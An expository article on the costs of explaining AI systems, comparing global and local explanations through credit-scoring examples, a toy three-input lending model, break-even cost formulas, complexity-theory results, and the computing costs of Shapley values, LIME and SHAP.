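# The costs of explaining AI systems, and how they bear on the choice between global and local explanations

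## What global and local explanations are, and seven ways they cost

An explanation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system describes, in terms a person can follow, how the system gets from its inputs to its outputs. A global explanation describes how the system behaves or works across all its inputs. A local explanation describes why the system gave one output, such as why it refused a particular loan application.

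*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem of explaining AI systems to the 1970s, when computer scientists were trying to make "expert systems", programs built from hand-written rules, understandable to their users. Research picked up again around 2016. By then, neural networks, which learn their rules from data, had become very accurate but nearly impossible to interpret, and European data protection law had made explanation a legal question.

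Both global and local explanations have costs. People have to write documentation or build software, computers have to run the software, and sometimes the organisation gives up accuracy or secrecy. An organisation incurs the costs of a global explanation mostly once per version of its model, and those of a local explanation each time somebody needs one.

### Two explanations from lending

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, publishes the rules of its credit score. The score runs from 100 to 999 and is based on twelve criteria, each worth a number of points. One criterion is whether a person has failed to pay a debt, and SCHUFA's *payment disruption criteria* list the exact points for it. Someone with no default on file gets 264 points. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100, which rises to 135 after one year and 152 after two. SCHUFA calculates no score while a default is still open.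 These rules are a global explanation because they hold for everyone the company scores and don't refer to any particular person.

Global explanations can be much coarser than that. myFICO's *What's in my FICO® Scores?* groups the data used by the American credit scoring company FICO into five categories and gives the weight of each: payment history counts for 35%, amounts owed for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types for 10% each. A reader learns roughly what counts, but could not calculate a score from these weights.

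One example of a local explanation is the letter that a lender in the United States sends to an applicant it has refused credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, offers lenders sample wording in its *Appendix C to Part 1002*. In the version for credit scoring, the lender tells the applicant that the application did not earn enough points and lists four reasons: too few bank references, type of occupation, too little credit experience, and the number of recent enquiries on the credit report. The lender also gives a brief global explanation in the same letter by stating that the system gives each item of information a numerical value based on the repayment histories of many earlier customers.

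*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a local explanation should answer at least one of three questions: which factors weighed most, whether changing one of those factors would have changed the outcome, and why two cases that look alike came out differently. The sample letter answers only the first, which is enough for the regulator. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

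### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

The SCHUFA score is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to read in full. Local explanations of such a model take almost no extra work. Someone who settled a default a year ago gets 135 points on that criterion, while someone with no recorded defaults gets 264. Anyone with the points table can therefore work out that the old default lowers the score by 129 points.

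A large neural network offers nothing comparable to read, so its owner needs a post hoc explanation, one computed after the fact for a model that was not built to be readable. A common technique, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model then serves as the explanation of that one output. Beaudouin and colleagues describe such methods as an educated guess at what happens inside the model, with no guarantee that the guess matches. Faithfulness is the usual term for how closely an explanation matches what the model did.

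Beaudouin and colleagues also treat "post hoc" as another name for "local", which causes trouble once costs come into it. Whether an explanation is global or local depends on how much of the system's behaviour it covers. Whether it is post hoc depends on how its maker obtained it. Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas, in CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), count both interpretable models and after-the-fact accounts of opaque ones as global. All four combinations exist:

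| | Interpretable model | Model not built to be readable |
|---|---|---|
| Global | The scorecard itself | A post hoc overview of which inputs usually matter, and how much |
| Local | One person's points, read off the scorecard | A post hoc estimate of which inputs moved one person's score |

### A model with three inputs

A toy model helps to make the difference exact. Suppose a lender records three yes-or-no facts about each applicant: a guarantor (x1), a steady income (x2) and a clean payment record (x3). The model approves if x1 is true, or if x2 and x3 are both true:

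approve = x1 OR (x2 AND x3)

Eight different applicants are possible, and the model approves five of them. The rule is short enough to be its own global explanation.

Suppose an applicant has a clean record but no guarantor and no steady income. The model rejects the application, and a local explanation would be that either a guarantor or a steady income would have changed the result. A second applicant has a steady income and a clean record but no guarantor. The model approves this application because of the income and record together.

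A lender that wanted to keep its rule secret might publish a coarser summary, like FICO's percentages. It could count how many of the eight possible applicants would get a different decision if one input were switched and the others stayed the same. Switching the guarantor changes the decision for six applicants, switching income for two, and switching the payment record for two. The guarantor is therefore the most important input overall, but having one made no difference to the second applicant, whom the model would have approved either way. myFICO gives a similar warning that its percentages describe the general population and may be different for a particular credit profile.

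### The seven costs

Beaudouin and colleagues sort the costs of explanation into seven categories. Many of these costs are hard to quantify, so they suggest that a designer at least rate each one low, medium or high and weigh it against the benefits, which should be larger. They do not divide the list into global and local costs, but they do link the costs involving decision logs, trade secrets and security to one type of explanation or the other. Readers have to infer how the remaining four (design, accuracy, later flexibility and innovation) relate to global and local explanations.

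The first cost is design. Algorithms can't explain their decisions by default, so engineers have to build in that ability. No single method suits every application, and legal standards vary by country, so a company may have to do the work several times. We can infer that design usually costs more for local explanations, because a team can write a manual alongside a finished system, but explaining individual decisions requires software that runs with it. The exception is a lender that gets its global explanation by building an interpretable model from the start.

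The next cost is lost accuracy, which arises when people choose a weaker model because they can explain it. The paper's example is money laundering. It cites estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of world GDP and that authorities seize less than 1% of them, so a bank that rejects a better detector because it cannot explain how it works may be doing society considerable harm. We infer that global explanation accounts for most of this loss, at least when it requires a model that is readable throughout, because that requirement rules some models out. A post hoc local explanation normally leaves the model unchanged, though Beaudouin and colleagues think that even an explanation layer on top of a model can reduce accuracy in some situations.

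Decision logs are stored records of the inputs, model version and output of each decision. The paper states explicitly that logs make local explanation after the fact straightforward but are very costly. One proposal it discusses would give autonomous vehicles the equivalent of a flight recorder, which could hold only the last three hours of driving. Logs also conflict with privacy rules. If an automatic border gate deletes its data, as European data protection principles require, no record remains to explain to a traveller why the gate stayed shut.

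Loss of trade secrets is mostly a cost of global explanation. This is also the paper's own view, since it lists source code as a form of global explanation and advises giving less detail where a description would reveal secrets. Forced disclosure interferes with a company's property and may hurt small competitors more than large ones. Source code often explains little about a machine learning model anyway. Local explanations can also reveal trade secrets, though this is an inference. In the toy model, if one applicant is told "approved because of your guarantor" and another is told "approved because of your income and payment record", they can put together the entire rule by comparing explanations.

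Explanation can also undermine security and other public policies. Criminals who know how a fraud detector works can evade it, and web publishers who know how a search engine ranks pages can push their own pages up. Beaudouin and colleagues connect this risk with the level of detail in the general description of a system, so it arises from global explanation. They also count data protection among the policies that explanation can obstruct. Local explanation creates that conflict because it involves keeping records about individuals.

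The sixth cost is reduced freedom to decide differently later. Giving a reason commits the decision-maker, at least implicitly, to applying it again, and it may not suit the next case. The paper's argument starts from the individual decision but, by inference, the cost is heavier for global explanations. Telling one applicant "too few bank references" creates one awkward precedent for a lender, whereas publishing its whole tariff fixes how it treats every applicant until it publishes a new one.

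The last item on the list is slower innovation. The paper cites the UK's data protection regulator, which found that new products appear so quickly that legal and compliance staff cannot get explainability into the specifications in time. If they insist on it, the launch is delayed. We can infer that this affects global explanation more, because each new version of a model needs a revised description before launch, while a post hoc method that uses only inputs and outputs can often be applied to the next version unchanged. This is the weakest of the four inferences, since a company that must give customers individual reasons has to test those before launch too.

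### Computing and the reader's time

The list has no separate entry for computing or for the time of the person who reads the explanation. Beaudouin and colleagues mention the reader's time, but as a circumstance that should shape the explanation. Maxwell, who also worked on the 2020 paper, identifies this gap more or less directly in the report with Dumas, where the first costs mentioned are human time and computer resources.

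Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed twenty finance professionals and defined cost as the computing and organisational resources that explanations take, including staff time. They treated speed separately, and Shapley values illustrate why. A Shapley value scores how much one input moved a prediction, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. Exact Shapley values take a lot of computing, and even a bank that can afford it might be unable to wait for the result in trading or fraud detection, where answers are needed almost at once.

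Doshi-Velez and colleagues illustrate the cost of labour with a comparison to medicine. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, which is why hospitals ask this of new doctors and not of experienced ones. This cost is local because it recurs with each decision. Reading time can be a cost of either global or local explanations. A long manual takes far less reading time in total if one auditor reads it than if a hundred thousand customers do, though it takes the same work to write.

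Researchers have studied these costs less than one might expect. *The Role of Explainable AI in Revolutionizing Human Health Monitoring* (2024), a review, found little work on the costs of explanation methods, and most comparisons between methods left them out.

### Fixed cost, marginal cost and the break-even point

An organisation pays a fixed cost once per model version, however many outputs it explains, and a marginal cost for each additional output.

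total cost = fixed cost + number of explained outputs × marginal cost

Local explanation usually takes some work up front and some more for each explanation. The CFPB describes one acceptable way for a lender to pick the reasons in a refusal letter. The lender calculates, once, the average points on each factor among applicants who only just passed. For each refused applicant, it then finds the factors on which that person fell furthest below those averages, which takes only a few subtractions per letter.

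Suppose option A has the higher fixed cost and option B the higher marginal cost. They cost the same at

break-even number = (fixed cost of A − fixed cost of B) ÷ (marginal cost of B − marginal cost of A)

Below that number B is cheaper, and above it A is.

Suppose the lender in the toy model bought the model from a supplier and cannot see the rule, only submit inputs and read the outputs. It wants to tell each applicant which single change would have altered the decision. Under option A, it runs the model once for each of the eight possible applicants, saves the results in a table and looks up every later answer there. Under option B, it runs the model on each real applicant's inputs and then on three variants, each with one input switched, which makes four runs per person. Counting only runs, the break-even number is 8 ÷ 4 = 2, so the table takes fewer runs in total from the third applicant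 on. With twenty yes-or-no inputs, option A takes 1,048,576 runs and option B takes 21 per person, so the break-even number is just under 50,000.

The count starts again with each model version. A lender with twenty inputs and 60,000 applicants to answer should build the table, unless it retrains the model halfway through, which leaves only 30,000 applicants per version.

Some of the seven costs do not fit the formula neatly, because they grow with the number of decisions, whether or not anyone asks for an explanation. A lender that wants to be able to explain any refusal must log them all, because it cannot know in advance who will complain. A less accurate model makes its extra mistakes across all applicants. The simplest fix is to estimate how many decisions a version will make and add these costs to its fixed cost. For a system that makes millions of decisions and explains a few hundred,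 they could well be most of the total.

### Two kinds of answer

In the worked case, the table can replace the separate local answers because it contains them. Most published global explanations do not contain the answers that individuals want, so comparing their cost with that of local explanations is little help in choosing between the two.

SCHUFA's new score is a good test because few global explanations are as complete. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), examines complaints that reached local advice centres between March and May 2026, after SCHUFA had switched to the new system. Some people's ratings had dropped although their finances had not changed, and they could not work out which factors were responsible. Some who wrote to SCHUFA received a general description of the procedure. The advice centres pass on only the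 more striking cases, so the complaints don't show how common these problems are, but they do show that the problems occur with a scorecard simple enough to add up by hand.

Part of the difficulty may be that answering "Why did my score fall?" requires comparing two versions of a model, and the tariff for the new one contains nothing about the old. A person also needs to know the inputs, and one of the complainants could not find out where SCHUFA had got the entry for the age of a home address.

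Local explanations can't replace a global one either. A regulator who collected every refusal letter from the toy lender might find that a thousand applicants were turned down for lack of a steady income, and still not know that a guarantor alone would have got each of them the loan.

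## What complexity theory proves about the difficulty of each kind

The break-even formula needs figures for fixed and marginal costs. Some of the firmest evidence on the computing part of both comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much work a problem requires. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposed ranking types of model by how hard it is to compute explanations of them. Later results showed, surprisingly, that certain global explanations of decision trees and neural networks are easier to compute than their local counterparts.

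### Polynomial time, NP-hard and worst case

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as the square or the cube. For a model with 60 inputs, an algorithm that takes 60 squared steps needs 3,600, which a computer finishes almost instantly. Trying every group of those inputs takes 2^60 steps, more than a billion billion, and each extra input doubles the number of steps. Theorists treat polynomial time as the rough limit of what is practical.

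NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers think none exists. All the hardness results below rest on that assumption. A coNP-complete problem is about as hard as an NP-complete one, but the evidence that is quick to check is for a "no" instead of a "yes". A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is harder still, since researchers expect that even a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly could not solve it quickly.

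These results describe the worst case. If a task is NP-hard for decision trees, every algorithm will be slow on some trees, but perhaps not on the tree that a particular lender uses. If a task can be solved in polynomial time, that bound on the running time holds for every tree.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Theorists can only prove things about explanations that are exactly defined, and most of this work uses two definitions. Under both, an explanation is a set of inputs, whereas Shapley values give every input a score. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values fix the output, whatever the other inputs are. In an example from Barceló and colleagues, a journal's software rejects a paper because it is over ten pages long and its font is smaller than 11 points, which is enough for rejection whatever else is true of the paper. A contrastive reason is a set of inputs that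 can alter the output if they are changed.

In the formulas, f is the model, x is the applicant in question, z is any possible applicant, and S is a set of inputs. The expression (x_S; z_rest) stands for an applicant with x's values on the inputs in S and z's values on the rest.

| | Local: one applicant x | Global: the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | for every z, f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) | for every x and every z, f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) |
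| Contrastive | for some z, f(z_S; x_rest) ≠ f(x) | for every x there is some z with f(z_S; x_rest) ≠ f(x) |

The toy lender approves anyone with a guarantor (x1), and anyone with both a steady income (x2) and a clean payment record (x3). The applicant (1,0,0) has only a guarantor. The set {x1} is a local sufficient reason for the approval, because the lender would approve an applicant with a guarantor whatever the values of x2 and x3. It is also a contrastive reason, because the lender would refuse this applicant without the guarantor.

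The only global sufficient reason is all three inputs together. The guarantor and the income, for example, don't settle every case, because the result for an applicant with an income but no guarantor depends on the payment record. A global contrastive reason can be smaller. Changing the guarantor and income inputs can reverse any applicant's result, whatever the payment record.

The full list of inputs is always a sufficient reason, so people look for small ones, and "small" has two meanings. A sufficient reason is cardinally minimal if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. It is subset-minimal if dropping any of its features would make it insufficient. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) use the toy lender's formula in *Unifying Formal Explanations* to show the difference. For the applicant (1,1,1), {x1} is cardinally minimal. The set {x2, x3} also guarantees approval, and dropping either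 feature would remove that guarantee, so it is subset-minimal. It is not cardinally minimal, because it has two features and {x1} has only one.

These strict definitions have a practical drawback: a single odd case can force another input into the reason. The probabilistic versions require only that the decision hold with probability at least δ, a threshold that the user chooses:

local score of S for x = Pr[ f(z) = f(x), given that z matches x on S ]

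global score of S = the average of the local score over all applicants x

For contrastive reasons, z matches x on everything outside S, and the score is the probability that f(z) differs from f(x).

Suppose all eight toy applicants are equally likely, and let S be {x1}. The lender approves all four applicants who have a guarantor, so any two of them get the same decision. It approves one of the other four, so two independent draws from that group agree with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625. The global score is (1 + 0.625) ÷ 2 = 0.8125. A lender that accepts δ = 0.8 could therefore name the guarantor alone, whereas the strict definition requires all three inputs.

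### Local reasons for trees and networks

Barceló and colleagues compared decision trees, linear models and neural networks. A decision tree runs a series of tests on the input, with each result determining the next test, until it reaches an output. A linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold.

Finding the smallest change that would flip one decision takes polynomial time for trees and linear models, and is NP-complete for neural networks. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for one decision is harder for trees and networks, but still takes polynomial time for linear models, because the algorithm can rank the inputs by how much each contributed to the applicant's total and add them in that order until they guarantee the decision. For a decision tree, the problem is NP-complete. Checking whether a given set of inputs is sufficient is quick, since it only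 requires following every branch those inputs leave open and seeing whether the verdicts agree, but there may be exponentially many sets to check. For a neural network, even this check is coNP-complete, and finding the smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

So the problem is hard even for decision trees, which people usually count among the most readable models. It becomes easy if the lender will accept a subset-minimal reason. The algorithm starts with all of the applicant's inputs and goes through them in turn, dropping each one if the rest still settle the decision. This works because a strict sufficient reason stays sufficient when an input is added, so if no single input can be dropped, no group of them can be either.

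Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that dropping inputs one at a time can fail to find a minimal explanation when δ is less than 1. Their counterexample is a tree with three yes-or-no inputs that refuses applicants with exactly two yeses and approves all others. If δ is 5/8, fixing all three inputs is enough to explain the approval of an applicant with three yeses. Fixing none is also enough, since the tree approves five of the eight possible applicants. But fixing any two gives a probability of approval of only 1/2, so an algorithm that drops one input at a time stops at the full set and never finds the empty one.

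Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds even a subset-minimal probabilistic reason for every tree and every δ. Arenas and colleagues found exceptions, including trees in which changing a "no" to a "yes" never turns an approval into a refusal. The toy lender's rule has this property, and many credit rules plausibly do too, at least if the lender words each input so that "yes" is the favourable answer. For such trees, dropping inputs one by one does find a subset-minimal reason, although finding the smallest reason can still be hard.

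### One strict global reason against many local ones

All of that concerned local explanations. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, worked out the global side and set the two next to each other. For the smallest strict sufficient reason, they got the following:

| Type of model | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
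| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

Global reasons are easier to find for trees and networks because each model has only one that is subset-minimal. For example, suppose a model has 21 yes-or-no inputs and approves anyone with at least eleven yeses. An applicant with 21 yeses has 352,716 equally short sufficient reasons, because any eleven of the inputs are enough for approval. The model's only subset-minimal global reason is all 21 inputs.

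Bassan and colleagues proved that this uniqueness holds for any model whose output varies at all. An input belongs to the strict global reason exactly when changing it alone would flip the decision for at least one possible applicant, so an algorithm can test the inputs one at a time rather than in groups. For a neural network, each test is still a hard problem, but a program that verifies network properties would need to run only about once per input. The local version could need exponentially many runs.

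Linear models show the reverse pattern, in which local explanations are easy to compute but global ones can be hard. For one applicant, each weight gives the exact contribution of an input. To decide whether an input can ever change the decision for any applicant, the algorithm has to find out whether some combination of the other weights falls just short of the pass mark. This is a form of the subset-sum problem, which is known to be hard, but only when the weights are large or very precise. With modest whole-number points like SCHUFA's, a standard method answers the question quickly by tabulating the reachable totals. A points-based scorecard therefore takes little computation to explain either locally or globally, despite the "coNP-complete" entry in the table.

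The advantage of global explanation also depends on the question. Bassan and colleagues found that identifying inputs that appear in every sufficient reason is easier locally than globally for neural networks. Working out what share of possible applicants would get the same decision is equally hard locally and globally for all three types of model.

Even in the easy cases, a strict global reason may be close to a list of everything the model uses, because it contains every input that can ever matter on its own. A lender could publish such a list with little need for an algorithm.

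### Why averaging makes the search easier

The 2026 paper by Bassan, Huang and Katz addresses this weakness by using probabilistic global reasons, where δ can be less than 1 and the reason can leave out inputs that rarely matter. Subset-minimal reasons are then not necessarily unique. In the toy model with δ = 0.87, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} both score 0.875 and are both subset-minimal, and larger models can have exponentially many such sets. The global score is still monotone, meaning that adding an input to S never lowers it.

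The local score lacks this property. The applicant (1,0,0) is approved, and someone who knew nothing about them would put the chance of approval at 5/8, or 0.625. Learning that the applicant has no steady income, which is true, would move that estimate further from the actual decision, to 0.5, because now only a guarantor can secure approval.

Across all eight applicants such losses can't outweigh the gains. Learning about income raises the local score by 0.125 for five of them and lowers it by the same amount for three, so the average goes up. Here is the general argument for a model with two possible outputs. Adding an input splits each group of applicants who looked alike on S into two parts. Let P be the share of the group in one part, and let g1 and g0 be the approval rates in the two parts. The group's score then rises by

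2 × P × (1 − P) × (g1 − g0)²

which cannot be negative. If the lender adds income to {x1}, nothing changes for people with a guarantor. The rest split into those with an income, half of whom succeed, and those without, none of whom do. Their score rises by 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × (1/2)² = 0.125, and because they make up half of all applicants, the global score rises by 0.0625, from 0.8125 to 0.875.

Monotonicity makes dropping inputs one at a time reliable again. The algorithm starts with all the inputs, repeatedly removes the one whose loss lowers the score least, and stops when any further removal would take the score below δ. With δ = 0.8, it reduces the toy lender's three inputs to {x1}. Every smaller group within the result scores below δ, because removing inputs never raises the score.

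Bassan and colleagues proved that an algorithm can find a subset-minimal global sufficient reason for a decision tree in polynomial time if the inputs are statistically independent. Finding a local one is NP-hard under the same assumption. They proved the same separation for neural networks and ensembles, which are large collections of trees that vote, when probabilities come from a fixed dataset. In that setting, the global algorithm works for any model that can itself be run in polynomial time.

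Finding the smallest probabilistic reason is harder, and for this task they proved approximation results. These results depend on how much an input adds to the score as the set grows. For global contrastive reasons with independent inputs, an input adds less as the set grows, a property called submodularity. In the toy model, income adds 0.125 to the contrastive score of the empty set but only 0.0625 once the set includes the guarantor. For global sufficient reasons, an input adds more as the set grows, which is called supermodularity.

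A greedy algorithm that starts with no inputs and repeatedly adds the most useful one uses both properties. For contrastive reasons, its answer is larger than the smallest possible one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rows in the dataset. The bound for sufficient reasons has an additional term that depends on how much the inputs interact. In the local setting, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within any bounded factor of the smallest, even when the dataset has only one row (again assuming P ≠ NP).

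### What the fixed dataset hides

The results for neural networks depend heavily on where the probabilities come from. Suppose no two applicants in a table of 1,000 past applicants have the same income. If z has to come from this table and match x on income, z can only be x itself. Income alone then gets a perfect global score, regardless of whether or how the model uses it. A designer can group incomes into bands, but the same problem arises with any combination of inputs that singles out individual rows.

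The approximation results also require independent inputs, which is hard to reconcile with treating the table as the whole distribution. If both assumptions hold, every combination of input values has to appear in the table. A table of 1,000 rows can then have at most nine yes-or-no inputs that vary, since ten would need 1,024 rows. Nine inputs form only 512 possible sets of inputs, so a computer can try them all. The polynomial-time result for subset-minimal reasons doesn't need independence, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

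Koriche and Bounia (November 2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, object to the fixed dataset on similar grounds. They argue that when there are many inputs, the dataset covers a negligible part of what the model could encounter, and an explanation fitted to it may miss interactions between inputs. They allow every combination of values, though they still assume independence. They also reverse the problem by fixing the maximum size k of the reason and looking for the set with the best global score.

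Their algorithm treats the model as a black box, submitting inputs and reading the outputs. It uses Fourier analysis to break the model's behaviour into components, each involving a particular group of inputs. It then estimates the large components, discards inputs that have little influence, and tries every set of up to k remaining inputs. With high probability, the result is within a chosen margin ε of the best possible. The running time is polynomial in the number of inputs but grows steeply with k.

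They tested it on neural networks trained on nine public datasets with 8 to 20 inputs, simplified to yes-or-no values. The new algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, against 211 for a greedy method that adds one input at a time. When the greedy method missed, its error was never more than 0.018 above the best possible. The greedy method also finished in a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes at k = 5 on the five datasets reported in most detail.

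The greedy method did much worse on artificial models that Koriche and Bounia designed to mislead it. In these models, several inputs matter only in combination, and one decoy input looks useful by itself. When the reason contained three or more inputs, the greedy method picked the decoy and got stuck in 28 of 30 runs. The new algorithm found the right set every time.

The greedy method looks like the better choice for most designers, unless they suspect interactions of this sort. The guarantee was loose in these tests, because ε was 0.35 and the best set's error can never exceed 0.5. With 20 inputs or fewer, a computer can find the best set exactly by enumeration, which is how Koriche and Bounia scored the results. A clever algorithm would be most useful for larger models, but at around 60 inputs theirs took several hours, no input passed the influence test, and the guarantee became trivial.

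### Short explanations and small models

A problem that is hard in general may be manageable when some part of it is small. In parameterised complexity, such a problem is called fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) × n^c, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant, and k is the quantity expected to be small. The running time may grow very quickly with k, but for any fixed k it grows only polynomially with n.

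*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, November 2025) shows that short sufficient reasons are probably hard to find even for a single decision tree. Finding a smallest sufficient reason of size k takes polynomial time for each fixed k, but the exponent grows with k, and under standard assumptions no algorithm can avoid this. Limiting the size of the model helps more than limiting the size of the reason. For an ensemble, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable if both the number of trees and the size of each tree are small.

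A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the answer. People find rule lists easy to read, but they are computationally harder to explain than decision trees. All the subset-minimal problems that Ordyniak and colleagues studied can be solved in polynomial time for a decision tree, but they are NP-hard or coNP-hard even for a single rule list with short rules. Much of the difficulty comes from checking whether the model gives every possible applicant the same answer, which is easy for a tree but hard for a list of overlapping rules.

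Ordyniak and colleagues define a global reason differently from Bassan and colleagues, as a set of inputs with particular values that guarantees one output. In the toy model, "has a guarantor" guarantees approval, and "no guarantor and no steady income" guarantees refusal. An applicant learns more from such a reason than from a bare list of inputs, but these reasons are about as hard to find as local sufficient reasons. The advantage that Bassan and colleagues found for global explanation therefore depends on their definition and does not carry over to every account of a whole model.

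### Using these results in a design

Some cases of an NP-hard problem are still practical to solve. A lender with twenty yes-or-no inputs can build the full table described in the break-even example and read off exact answers of every kind. For larger decision trees, Arenas and colleagues translated the search for a smallest reason into a logic puzzle and gave it to a SAT solver, a program highly optimised for such puzzles. In their experiments, which included a standard set of handwritten digit images, solvers could handle practical cases. Given the hardness proofs, a designer still should not promise that every applicant will get the shortest possible sufficient reason within a fixed time.

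Many applicants would rather know what to change, which is easier to compute. Ordyniak and colleagues point out that, for any model that is quick to run, an algorithm can find a smallest contrastive reason (a smallest set of changes that would alter the decision) by trying all small sets of changes. With twenty yes-or-no inputs and up to three changes, there are 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350 variants to run per applicant. A lender can calculate this number in advance, and it is the same for a neural network as for a tree. Allowing a fourth change would raise the total to 6,195, so the method depends on people wanting short answers, which they usually do.

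A global reason is computed once for all applicants. Koriche and Bounia's algorithm needed 41 minutes for the German credit dataset, which has 20 inputs. If a lender divides that time among 60,000 applicants, it comes to about 0.04 seconds each. But the short computing time doesn't help an applicant who learns nothing from the reason. On that dataset, the best three-item reason consisted of whether the person has a checking account, whether the loan runs for more than 18 months, and whether savings are below 100. Such a reason doesn't show which answers help. Koriche and Bounia note that it only identifies the tests that largely determine the prediction.

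A global reason can also be wrong for the person reading it. The best one-item global reason for the toy lender is the guarantor, {x1}. But for the applicant (0,1,1), who was approved on income and payment record, the local score of {x1} is only 0.25. Someone told only that the guarantor is what counts, and that this applicant has none, would guess that the lender had refused the loan.

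## Measured computing costs of explaining single predictions

Complexity theory shows how the work of explaining a model grows with its size, but a designer also needs to know how many seconds or extra model runs one explanation takes. Most measurements concern methods that score how far each input moved a prediction. The best known are LIME and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100,000 citations for the two. A single explanation takes from under a tenth of a millisecond to more than twenty minutes, depending on the method, the model and the hardware.

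### Shapley values for one applicant

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply the idea to a model, imagine someone who guesses its output for one applicant while learning the applicant's inputs one at a time. Each new input shifts the guess, and the size of the shift can depend on what the guesser has already learned. The Shapley value of an input is its average shift over all possible orders. In symbols, for input i out of n:

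φ(i) = (1/n) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ] ÷ C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others vary. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets that leave out i and are the same size as S.

The toy lender's rule is guarantor OR (income AND record), and the applicant (1,0,0) has only a guarantor. If all eight possible applicants are equally likely, the guesser starts from a 0.625 chance of approval. The table shows how each input shifts that chance in each of the six orders.

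| Order of learning | Guarantor | Income | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, income, record | +0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Guarantor, record, income | +0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Income, guarantor, record | +0.5 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Income, record, guarantor | +0.5 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Record, guarantor, income | +0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Record, income, guarantor | +0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.458** | **−0.042** | **−0.042** |

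The three values add up to 0.375, the gap between the starting guess of 0.625 and the actual output of 1. Exact Shapley values always add up to this gap, so anyone can use the sum to check a program's calculation.

The missing income gets a small negative score, even though the guarantor alone was enough for approval, because learning about the income before the guarantor makes approval look less likely. An input can therefore have a non-zero Shapley value without being part of the shortest sufficient reason.

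### Why exact values are often out of reach

Three inputs form 2³ = 8 sets, and n inputs form 2^n. A lender whose model has twenty yes-or-no inputs, and who has already built the full table from the break-even example, can work out everyone's Shapley values from that table without running the model again. Evaluating every set soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows, since a model with 58 inputs has about 290 million billion sets.

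The structure of some models makes exact Shapley values easier to compute. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that, if the inputs are independent, computing these values is as hard as computing the model's average output. That average is easy to compute for linear regression and for decision trees, where each leaf's output is weighted by the probability of reaching it. The problem is #P-hard for logistic regression, which uses an S-shaped curve to turn a weighted sum into a probability, and for neural networks built from the same curve. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem, which is harder than finding one.

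Finding smallest sufficient reasons shows the opposite pattern, since it is easy for linear models that give a yes or no but NP-complete for decision trees. The computation needed therefore depends on the kind of explanation as well as the type of model.

Correlated inputs make exact Shapley values harder to compute, and the problem can be intractable even for linear regression. The term *Shapley value* also refers to several quantities, because the unknown inputs can be varied in more than one way. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows that the difficulty depends on the variant, the model and the distribution of the data.

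Computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general, so practitioners use two kinds of faster methods, which *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls model-agnostic and model-specific. Model-agnostic methods work on any model that can be run, and mostly rely on random sampling. Model-specific methods save time by using the structure of one type of model, though some give only approximate results.

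### Sampling with SHAP and LIME

The simplest sampling method tries a few random orders of the inputs instead of every order. According to *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024), this takes m × n + 1 runs of the model for m orders and n inputs. For a model with 58 inputs, twelve orders take 697 runs.

The result is an estimate, and in the toy model it can be rough. A single random order gives the missing income a score of either −0.125 or 0, when the true score is −0.042. With twelve orders the typical error is about 0.017, or 40% of the true score. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. Two people who explain the same decision with different random draws will also get slightly different scores.

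KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, samples sets of inputs and runs the model for each set with those inputs kept and the rest replaced. It then fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. With the right weights, the coefficients estimate the Shapley values. LIME uses nearly the same procedure with different weights, so its coefficients describe the model's behaviour around one case but are not Shapley values.

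Rawal and colleagues report default settings of 500 extra model runs per explanation for the text version of SHAP and 5,000 for LIME. KernelSHAP for tables often needs more, because it fills in missing inputs from a set of background cases and runs the model again for each case. At the defaults Rawal and colleagues report, explaining 1,000 decisions adds 500,000 runs for SHAP and 5 million for LIME. A company that pays a supplier for each model call has to pay for all these extra runs.

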